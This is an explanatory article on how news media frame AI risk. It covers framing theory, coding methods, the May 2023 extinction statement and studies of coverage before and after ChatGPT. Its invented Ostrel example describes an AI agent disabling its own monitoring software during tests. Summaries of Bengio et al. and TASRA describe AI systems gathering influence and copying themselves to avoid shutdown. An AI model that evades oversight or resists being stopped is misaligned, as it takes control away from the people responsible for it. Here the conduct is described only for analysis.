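# Media coverage of AI risk and the framing of societal-scale disruption

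## What is a news frame, and how could it change what a reader believes?

Media coverage of AI risk is reporting by newspapers, broadcasters and websites on harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause. Some of it covers immediate harms, which AI systems already cause. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) gives the examples of hiring tools that reproduce sexist bias, surveillance of whole populations, fake news reports and AI-assisted crime. Other coverage concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In both cases, reporters have to decide what goes in the headline, whom to quote and whether to mention how likely the harm is. Communication researchers study these decisions as framing.

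### Entman's definition

Many studies of framing start from a definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A text need not include all four, and one sentence can include several. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

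A frame also includes what the coverage leaves out. Entman observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians on both sides had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so readers seldom came across the idea and had little occasion to favor it.

### One event, two reports

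Researchers who test frames usually separate a story's core facts from the parts that carry the frame, such as the headline, the opening, the choice of quotations and the ending. De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, describes an experiment whose designers wrote different opening and closing paragraphs around an identical middle. The same method works on an invented event. Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, misbehaves at an invented company, and that every newspaper prints this paragraph:

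> During safety tests in March, an AI agent made by Ostrel switched off the software that was recording its actions. It did so in 3 of 200 runs. Engineers noticed within an hour and stopped the tests. No customer had access to the agent.

An alarmist report could wrap the paragraph like this:

> **"We could all die": scientist's warning after AI blinds its makers**
>
> A machine has switched off the software that watches it, and a scientist who studied the case fears that the human race may not survive its successors.
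>
> [The shared paragraph]
>
> "If we lose control of systems like this, we could all die," the scientist said, and called on governments to halt the tests.

And a measured one like this:

> **AI agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 tests; experts split on the cause**
>
> Five outside researchers have examined why an AI agent disabled its own monitoring software. Three blame a badly worded instruction, and two suspect the agent was avoiding oversight.
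>
> [The shared paragraph]
>
> "If we lose control of systems like this, we could all die," said one of the two, who puts the chance of that at about 5 percent this century and calls the figure a personal judgement. She wants governments to halt the tests. The other four would let them continue under outside inspection.

Both reports cover the same event, use the same quotation from the same scientist, and contain no false statements, but they differ on all four of Entman's jobs. The alarmist report presents the survival of humanity as the problem and the machine as the cause. It implies that carrying on would be reckless, and it mentions one remedy. The measured report presents an odd test result as the problem, with extinction as a possible distant consequence, and treats the cause as an open question. It passes hardly any moral judgement and mentions two remedies.

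Alarmist framing puts catastrophe first and leaves out its probability, the evidence for it or expert disagreement. Measured framing states the danger along with its probability and time span, the evidence for it and any expert disagreement. Both terms describe how a danger is presented, not how large it is. If the scientist had put the chance at 50 percent, a measured report would have included that figure, and might well have frightened more people than the alarmist one.

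### Different facts, or the same fact in different words

Each Ostrel report stresses considerations that the other plays down or omits. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this emphasis framing. A narrower kind, which Druckman calls equivalency framing (other writers say "equivalence"), changes only the words and keeps the information identical. For example, "unemployment is 5 percent" is equivalent to "employment is 95 percent", and "the agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 runs" is equivalent to "the agent left its monitor on in 197 of 200 runs".

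In the classic demonstration of equivalence framing, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78 percent chose the second.

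Because only the wording changed, the wording must have caused the reversal. Emphasis framing doesn't allow such a clear inference. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that when two texts contain different information, one may simply be more persuasive. They think this problem is serious enough that scholars should give up the general term "framing". If readers of the alarmist Ostrel report come away more worried, the cause may be the headline, the missing 5 percent, or the absence of the three researchers.

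De Vreese had already argued for the broader notion of a frame, on the grounds that most political and social issues do not reduce to two logically identical scenarios. That seems right for news about AI, since reporters hardly ever choose between two stories with exactly the same content. But the warning from Cacciatore and his co-authors still applies to the interpretation of results. An experiment that compares two whole articles measures the combined effect of all their differences, and only a design that changes one element at a time can show which element mattered.

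### Single events, wider patterns and sheer volume

Both Ostrel reports are episodic, meaning they cover one event. A thematic report would set the incident among others, perhaps covering how often AI agents tamper with their monitors and what the law then requires of companies. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic stories to a telephoto lens and thematic ones to a wide-angle lens. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) classified 399 articles about AI and found that 61 percent were episodic, 27 percent were thematic and the rest were mixed. Articles mainly about threats tended to be thematic.

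The difference may affect whom readers blame. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied television news about problems such as poverty and terrorism. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he writes that episodic reports lead viewers to hold private individuals responsible and to overlook what governments did or failed to do. An episodic story about Ostrel might similarly turn readers against Ostrel without making them think about regulation, though findings about television reports on poverty may not apply to newspaper reports on software.

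Agenda-setting is a separate influence, in which the amount of coverage affects which issues people think are important. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe the difference between agenda-setting and framing as the difference between whether people think about an issue and how they think about it. If ten newspapers ran the measured Ostrel report on their front pages for a week, AI could rise on the public's list of concerns even though none of the coverage was alarmist.

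The idea took its modern form in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a 1972 study of the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what they thought the government should concentrate on. They then measured how prominently the newspapers, magazines and television news serving those voters covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the coverage was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fitted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", even when it fails to tell them what to think. McCombs and Shaw warned that the correlation did not prove that coverage had shaped voters' priorities, since journalists and voters might both have been responding to the candidates.

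### Four things that can change in a reader

A frame in a newspaper is not yet a frame in anybody's head. Druckman keeps "frames in communication" apart from "frames in thought", and Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. When a report does have an influence, it can work on at least four things, and each needs its own question:

| What may change | A question that would measure it |
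|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction? |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI causes human extinction this century? |
| Factual understanding | In how many of the 200 tests did the agent switch off its monitor? |
| Support for policy | Should governments halt tests like Ostrel's? |

These answers can change independently. The alarmist report may frighten a reader who already gives extinction a 5 percent chance without changing her estimate, because it makes a familiar possibility vivid but supplies no number. The measured report may raise one reader's estimate from zero and lower another's from 40 percent. Averaging those two readers' estimates could hide both changes, or show a fall even though the report made the reader who started at zero take extinction seriously for the first time.

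Understanding is just as loosely related to worry, perceived likelihood and policy support. Readers of either report can learn that the agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 runs and be either reassured or disturbed by that figure. Nguyen and Hekman cite a British survey in which almost half the respondents understood fairly accurately what AI is, while many held distorted views of its impact. Policy support also depends on beliefs about who is responsible and whether a remedy would work. Somebody who puts the danger at 1 percent may support a halt because the stakes are so high, while somebody who is terrified may oppose one because he expects other countries to carry on. So a finding that an article raised worry doesn't establish what readers now think is likely, what they know or what they would vote for.

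### Counting frames: content analysis

Researchers study how the press writes about AI through content analysis, the systematic coding of many news items. Chuan and colleagues, for example, searched the archives of five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles from between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. They then wrote a codebook, a set of rules for classifying texts, that listed topics, types of risk and benefit, and how specifically an article discussed each one. Three trained graduate students applied it.

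The coders have to agree with one another, or the results describe the coders more than the articles. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that nobody should trust conclusions from such data until the researchers have demonstrated this reliability. Chuan's team tested it on 40 articles and reached an average of 0.8 on one common index. Another standard measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for lucky agreement:

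$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The correction for chance matters most when a category is rare, as extinction warnings may be. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks 10 as alarmist, but they mark only 5 of the same articles. They agree on 90 articles and disagree on 10. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have disagreed on only about 18, so alpha is 1 − 10/18, or roughly 0.45. That is below Krippendorff's cut-off, which the online guide *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives as 0.667.

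Software lets researchers analyse larger samples. Nguyen and Hekman analysed 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They used a program to group articles by their characteristic words, and a dictionary of terms that signal particular risks. Such methods are easy to repeat but crude, since a word list cannot distinguish a warning about extinction from an article that mocks the warning.

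Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can follow a written codebook, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, tested them on 3,314 articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently did better, and the models always needed some human checking. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. Recent models agreed with careful human coders about as often as those coders agreed with each other. Both findings can be right, because the second study used newer models and yes-or-no questions are easier than identifying the frames of a whole article. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models tended to disagree on the same texts that divided people,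 and that a clearer codebook reduced the disagreement. For a word as vague as "alarmist", the codebook probably matters more than whether a person or a model does the coding.

Coders can agree with one another and still not measure the concept the researcher intended, so agreement does not guarantee validity. If they count every mention of extinction as alarmist, they will agree closely but misclassify the restrained Ostrel report. Tallies can mislead even when the coding is right. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative statements as if all were equally prominent, although some people see the headline but never reach the ninth paragraph.

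A content analysis can show how common a frame is, where it appears and whether it is spreading. It cannot show how the frame affects readers, and Chuan and colleagues state that they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion. It also cannot show whether the articles are accurate unless someone checks them against the evidence.

### Testing effects: survey experiments

To test whether a frame changes what readers believe, researchers can run a survey experiment. They recruit hundreds or thousands of people and randomly assign each one to read the alarmist report, the measured report or, in the control group, an unrelated article or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and existing fear of AI, so a later difference in their answers comes from either the text or chance. Statistical tests estimate how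 much of the difference chance could explain.

If readers of the alarmist report are more worried than readers of the measured one, the alarmist report may have frightened people or the measured one may have calmed them. Researchers can tell which happened only by comparing both groups with a control group that read neither report.

Researchers express the result as an effect size, commonly the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If worry on a scale from 0 to 10 averages 6.0 after the alarmist report and 5.5 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect size is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. By convention this is small, and the two groups' answers would overlap almost entirely. Statistical significance alone is little evidence of how much a text matters, because even a much smaller difference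 is significant in a large enough sample.

Such an experiment shows that a particular text changed particular answers, usually within minutes of reading. Participants read what the researchers give them, whereas newspaper readers skip articles, see rival accounts and hear the same warning for months. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on framing in language, call it powerful but say its effects are not inevitable, since people can reframe an issue for themselves. Researchers may also test wording no journalist would use, and so measure a reaction that nobody has outside the laboratory. De Vreese therefore wants studies of framing effects to be based on frames that content analysis has found in real news.

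## What does "societal-scale" mean, and how did it enter news about AI?

A societal-scale risk is one whose harm would fall on a whole society or on humanity, rather than only on particular users or groups. The invented agent at Ostrel switched off its monitor without hurting anybody, so it caused no societal-scale harm. The scientist feared that the agent's successors could kill everyone, which would be such a harm. A banking panic set off by similar agents would also count, because the term describes how widely a harm spreads, and the harm need not be fatal.

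### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

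The word "other" makes extinction from AI one societal-scale risk among several. The category must be wider than extinction, because pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people without wiping out humanity. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it, as could someone who put it at 50. A longer text with figures would probably have drawn fewer signatures. The Center explained in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped that a short statement would make this easier and show how many experts shared the concern.

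The Center for AI Safety already used the phrase, since its stated mission was to reduce societal-scale risk from AI. Yet the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) ended with "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline left out the statement's references to "societal-scale", "priority" and pandemics, so the Center had shortened the statement before any journalist did. It had also changed the claim, because the signatories had endorsed a view about what the world should work on, whereas the headline compares the size of two dangers.

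### Which words reached the headlines

Reporters made similar cuts. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* both put "risk of extinction" in quotation marks. A newspaper story, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, used the phrase without quotation marks. The business magazine *Entrepreneur* ran an article by Dan Bova headlined *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Two trade publications ran calmer headlines: MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction* and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023), which continued "Treat AI Risks as Global Priority".

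The table shows where three terms from the statement appear in each report's headline, subheading or first sentence. It excludes later quotations of the statement.

| Report | "Extinction" | "Priority" | "Societal-scale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Headline and first sentence | First sentence | Absent |
| Engadget | Headline | Subheading | Absent |
| *AI poses risk of extinction* | Headline | Absent | Absent |
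| Bova | Subheading | Absent | Absent |
| MeriTalk | Headline | Absent | First sentence, as "societal risk" |
| AIwire | Absent ("existential threat" in the first sentence) | Headline | Absent |

"Extinction" remained in five of the six, "priority" in three and "societal-scale" in none. Five of the reports quoted the full sentence further down, where readers could find the missing words. Six reports are too few to estimate how the press as a whole behaved.

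Dropping "societal-scale" probably made little difference to readers, because pandemics and nuclear war convey the size of the danger better than the adjective does. Dropping "priority" mattered more, because it was the remedy, in Entman's terms, and without it a recommendation becomes an assessment of danger. The newspaper story opened by reporting that AI "could create as high a risk of killing off humankind as nuclear war", a claim about relative probability that nobody had signed. AIwire kept the remedy but dropped the mention of extinction, so someone who read only its headline might have thought of biased software.

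The statement did not include the signatories' estimate of the probability, so the headlines could not report one. Reporters could still ask for the reasoning behind the statement. CBS News called it "brief and ominous", noted that it did not explain how AI would come to threaten humanity, and printed an emailed answer from the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. He wrote of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including new bioweapons and an economy so automated that people could no longer switch the machines off. His answer gave CBS readers the missing adjective, "societal-scale", and some examples of how the harm could happen.

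### Critch and Russell's definition

Seventeen days after the statement, Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the term in *TASRA*. They distinguish harms to individual persons from harms "on the scale of an entire society", which they call societal-scale harms. Harms to individuals and groups also count once they are sufficiently widespread, though the two set no threshold. A hiring program that unfairly rejects one applicant harms an individual, but if most large employers adopt it, the harm may become societal-scale. The term can therefore cover many immediate harms as well as extinction.

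Critch and Russell then sort societal-scale harms into six types based on who is responsible. They ask whether one identifiable group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect, whether they anticipated harm, and whether they intended it.

| Type | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
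| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected no major effect | Machine-written hate speech leaks from a laboratory and spreads online |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a major effect but no substantial danger | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who allow harm as a side effect of profit or influence | A company grows by creating problems that only its own tools can solve |
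| Criminal weaponization | Criminals who intend harm | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |
| State weaponization | Governments that intend harm | A state uses AI in war or against its own population |

The most detailed illustration of diffused responsibility is a story that Critch and Russell call the Production Web. It begins with competing companies that sell software to help managers. The software proves able to do most of the managers' work, and an engineering version can improve the software itself. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people can. Products get cheaper, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

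Companies that keep human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other because they can negotiate faster that way. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the others need without human input. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives.

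Auditors cannot follow what these companies do. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, everyone depends on them for basic needs and nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. At best, humanity shuts the system down and endures decades of economic disruption and deprivation. At worst, it fights the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence.

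The story is fiction and includes no estimate of how likely such an outcome is. The outcome depends on regulators failing repeatedly, though Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries as evidence that an industry can resist regulation for a long time. The catastrophe would be hard for a newspaper to cover because it has no date. Accurate reports from the early years would describe cheaper goods and early retirement, and no single event would later force an editor to change the story.

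### From "societal-scale" to "extreme"

In October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which has a section called "Societal-scale risks". The section begins with injustice, social instability and a weakened "shared understanding of reality", and goes on to terrorism, automated warfare and mass surveillance. It then discusses autonomous AI, meaning systems that can plan and act in pursuit of goals.

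They describe two ways people could lose control of such systems. Somebody might give an AI system harmful goals, on purpose or by accident, and the system might then gather money and influence and copy itself to avoid being stopped. Or companies and armies might voluntarily hand over decisions to AI because rivals that did so were faster and cheaper. They warn that either could end in the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

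Bengio and colleagues put discrimination and extinction in one section because, they argue, present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions, so better oversight would help against both. If they are right, the broad label groups problems that belong together. But it also lets other people add to the list. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research centre at Berkeley, announced the paper, it quoted a summary that included "rapid job displacement" among the risks, although the paper's own section on societal-scale risks does not list job loss.

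In May 2024, *Science* published a revised version, which Bengio and colleagues retitled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They kept the section heading, and the list of dangers under it was nearly the same, although "extreme" describes severity and "societal-scale" describes breadth. In the new abstract, they also acknowledged a lack of consensus about how such risks arise and how to manage them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, uses a third term, "systemic risks", for a chapter on labour markets, the environment, privacy and copyright, and it covers malicious use and malfunctions separately.

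In October 2023, the news site Common Dreams used the phrase in a headline, *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*, but replaced "risks" with "damage". "Damage" sounds more definite, although "avoid" makes clear that it has not happened yet. The article quotes the paper at length and gives a fair idea of its range. It never mentions extinction, whereas reporters in May had kept that word and dropped "societal-scale".

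### Why "disruption" is a different word

"Disruption" often appears near these terms, but unlike a risk, which is a possible future harm, a disruption may already be under way, and some people may welcome it. The word can cover mass job loss, courts or schools that cannot cope with machine-written documents, a slow decline in human influence, and outright catastrophe.

"Disruption" also has a favourable sense in business. In the 1990s the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen popularised "disruptive" as a term for cheaper or simpler products that eventually overturn established companies, and start-ups have boasted of being disruptive ever since. An investor may therefore see an opportunity in the headline "AI will disrupt accounting", while an accountant may see a threat. In his email to CBS News, Hendrycks used the word for the milder of two outcomes, warning that growing dependence on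 AI could make shutting it down "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

That warning resembles what researchers now call gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea in a 2025 conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state both through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to run them. A government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI replaces human labour and thought, that reason weakens, and so may the explicit controls. Even without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI's abilities, the loss of influence could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

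*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of "less severe disruptions" that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In one version, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper suggests that governments might interrupt this sequence by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Ordinary job losses are therefore weak evidence that the sequence has begun.

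In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that researchers disagree about how serious the danger is and that it is unclear what anyone could do about it, but considers the problem potentially very important. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in such scenarios and points out that they all assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption while human power declines.

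Some coverage has been cautious. The Decoder's headline, *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*, attributes the claim to a study and uses the word "could". On 19 October 2026 CBS News ran a feature with a more dramatic headline, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, and a summary line quoting a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". The word "doom" emphasizes the end of a process that would consist mostly of undramatic changes. The headline's "may be" applies to how hard the scenario is to stop, not to whether it will happen. Like "societal-scale", "civilization-scale" conveys breadth without giving a probability.

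The exact phrase "societal-scale disruption" does not appear in these headlines, the May 2023 statement or the October 2023 paper. There is no good evidence that newsrooms use it as an established term. It is more useful as a description of upheaval that AI causes across work, institutions or public life, with or without a catastrophe.

### One label for a market crash and an extinction

The broad label can help readers notice harms that have no single victim. On 6 May 2010, stock-trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that, by Critch and Russell's account, wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Nobody planned it, and no single company was responsible. Reporters who need a culprit and an injured person may find little to write about, or may blame whichever company is easiest to name. The email assistant in *TASRA* is even harder to report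 because it makes millions of people only slightly more anxious and secretive, and years pass before everyone notices.

The flash crash, the email assistant and the Production Web all fit the definition of a societal-scale harm but have little else in common.

| | Flash crash | Email assistant | Production Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Yes, in 2010 | No, the story is fictional | No, the story is fictional |
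| How severe is it? | Very large but brief financial losses | Widespread anxiety and distrust | Decades of deprivation, or extinction |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, and they did | Perhaps, once they notice | Only at enormous cost, if at all |
| What causes it? | Trading programs reacting to each other | One product learning from its users' approval | Competition among automated companies |

Neither the label nor the taxonomy indicates how severe a harm is. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's categories do not explicitly consider the killing of all humans, even though the Production Web scenario can end that way. The type "bigger than expected", for example, could include both a leaked file of insults and a leaked weapon that killed everyone.

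More frightening labels are also ambiguous. Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, with "doom" meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. A reporter who called this a 70 to 80 percent chance of extinction would be applying his estimate to a different outcome.

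## How alarmist is news coverage of AI?

Most of the AI news that researchers have studied is not alarmist. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, studies of whole articles usually found somewhat more coverage of benefits than of dangers, and very little of human extinction. In the six months after the release, the amount of AI news multiplied, and a larger share of it dealt with danger. Much of that coverage was about fraud, cheating or unexplained "risks".

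No study reports how common alarmist framing is in news coverage of AI. Researchers have instead counted mentions of benefits and drawbacks, emotional words, or words associated with danger. A careful report on a dangerous product could score high on all of these measures without being alarmist.

### Before ChatGPT

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) studied one of the longer records of AI coverage, from 1985 to 2020. They used software to sort 10,089 articles about AI and automation from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* into topics, then read every tenth article, 1,039 in all, and derived ten frames from them. The frames ranged from the most hopeful, "Gate to heaven", in which machines free people from work, to the darkest, "Frankenstein monster", in which AI threatens humanity or takes control away from it.

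The most common frames fell between these two: AI as a "Helping hand", AI with a "Shortcoming", and AI as a source of "Conflict". Overall, the coverage leaned towards dystopia until the end of the 1990s and towards utopia afterwards. Even the "Frankenstein monster" frame is a poor measure of how many stories were about extinction, because Cools and colleagues also applied it to stories about machines taking people's jobs, and it was especially prominent in articles about work.

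Chuan and colleagues studied 399 articles published in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. They found that 52.9 percent mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 47.6 percent mentioned at least one risk. About a quarter of the articles mentioned both, and about as many mentioned neither. "Threat" was the main topic of only 34 articles, or about one in twelve, though mentions of it reached a new high in 2018.

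The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit, on a three-point scale. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit, while threats to human existence and machines running out of control scored low. The articles therefore described the gravest dangers in the least detail. This is a better indicator of alarmism than the count of risks and benefits, because a reader who is told that AI threatens humanity, but not how, has no evidence to weigh.

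Coverage grew more critical during the 2010s. Nguyen and Hekman analyzed 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021, using a program that scores each article by how closely its words relate to lists of positive and negative terms. The two technology publications were slightly more positive than the two newspapers, with *Gizmodo* averaging 0.32 and *The New York Times* −0.15. That gap is only about half the typical spread among one outlet's articles. About 55 percent of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and false information. The list did not include extinction, so the growing attention to risk that they measured was to immediate harms.

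*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines coverage from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, so every article whose tone it describes predates ChatGPT. The sample consists of 208 articles with AI in the title or first paragraph: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three graduate students coded 40 variables, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha.

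Benefits dominated 46 percent of the 208 articles, and costs dominated 37 percent. The costs were mostly mundane. Over half of the articles mentioned that AI worked badly or had technical limits, while only five raised fears of mass job loss and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Emba warned in *The Washington Post* that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such passages were "a very minor part of the coverage", even in that newspaper.

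Vicsek and colleagues tested the complaint that the press hypes AI by making extravagant promises for it. In the year they studied, most articles made no such promises, and disappointment with AI was more common than excitement. Ninety percent of articles concentrated on the present. About two in five compared the present with the future, and the great majority of those expected improvement. Articles that discussed only the present were gloomier, with costs dominating in 48 percent and benefits in 39 percent, and their bad news was about products that already existed.

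### What changed in the six months after the launch

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and removed those that required a subscription, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. That left 18 sites, among them the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. After discarding duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023.

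Their method has four steps:

1. Extract every sentence that mentions AI. There were 49,120.
2. Have a language-processing program label the "semantic frames" in those sentences. It found 420,155.
3. Choose the frames connected with danger, 19 in all, and compare how often they occur before and after the launch.
4. Have two people read 400 sentences that contain a danger frame, half from each period, and judge whether AI is the source of the danger.

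A semantic frame is a linguist's outline of a type of situation and the roles within it. The word "warning", for example, evokes a frame called *Warning*, which has roles for a speaker, a message and a topic. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists fill the speaker role. A semantic frame differs from a news frame in Entman's sense because a word can evoke it whatever the writer wanted to emphasise.

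The share of articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent afterwards. Both of the invented Ostrel reports would probably count, because their shared paragraph opens with "During safety tests in March, an AI agent", and words such as "safe" can evoke a danger frame. The scientist's closing quotation would not count in either report, because it does not mention AI by name. The percentage therefore cannot distinguish alarmist articles from measured ones.

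Part of the rise may come from articles saying more about AI. They mentioned it 11.8 times on average after the launch, up from 8.8 before, and each extra sentence is another chance for a danger word to appear. This cannot be the whole explanation, since danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. But about four-fifths of that growth came from two frames, *Warning* and *Risky_situation*. A head teacher's warning about cheating in exams and a prediction of extinction both evoke *Warning*. The frame for catastrophes made up 0.13 percent of all frames before the launch and 0.12 percent after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

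The two human readers found a larger change than the program did. The table gives both readers' counts, out of 200 sentences from each period.

| Role of AI in the sentence | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |
| – of which, danger to humanity | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| – of which, broad or unspecified danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| Neutral or unclear | 74 and 80 | 37 and 36 |
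| Protection against danger | 56 and 58 | 35 and 29 |

Before ChatGPT's release, only about a third of the sentences with a danger frame described AI as the threat. Many of the others described it as helping to reduce a danger. After the release, about two-thirds described AI as the threat. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that the narrative shifted "from seemingly balanced to much more alarmist".

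The first half of that conclusion is sound, but "alarmist" goes beyond what the readers coded. They recorded whether a sentence presented AI as the danger, and did not judge whether it exaggerated the danger or left out the evidence. Chatbots had made it easier to cheat in exams and to write convincing fraudulent emails, so accurate coverage would also have contained more sentences about danger. Among the sentences that presented AI as a threat, the share about danger to humanity fell from about a third to about a quarter. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, stayed at about 1.9 percent of the total.

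The doubling of unspecified dangers is better evidence of alarmism, as are the vague threats Chuan and colleagues found, for the same reason. But a sentence taken out of its article may look vaguer than it was, because the next sentence may explain the danger.

The number of articles changed much more than their tone. The 18 sites published an average of 132 AI articles a month before the launch and 842 a month afterwards. Multiplying by the percentages above gives about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before the launch and about 377 after it. With no change in tone, the extra volume would have raised the figure to about 317. Google's search engine, which supplied the articles, may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. Still, general news readers must have seen AI presented as a danger far more often in 2023 than in 2022, mostly because of agenda-setting (more coverage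 of AI) rather than framing.

The period ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so it includes hardly any of the coverage that followed. Consistent with the sentence readings, *Exploring AI identity* (2025) reports that news sites in Singapore wrote about conversational AI more in terms of risk, regulation, responsibility and conflict after ChatGPT appeared.

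### Headlines and the articles under them

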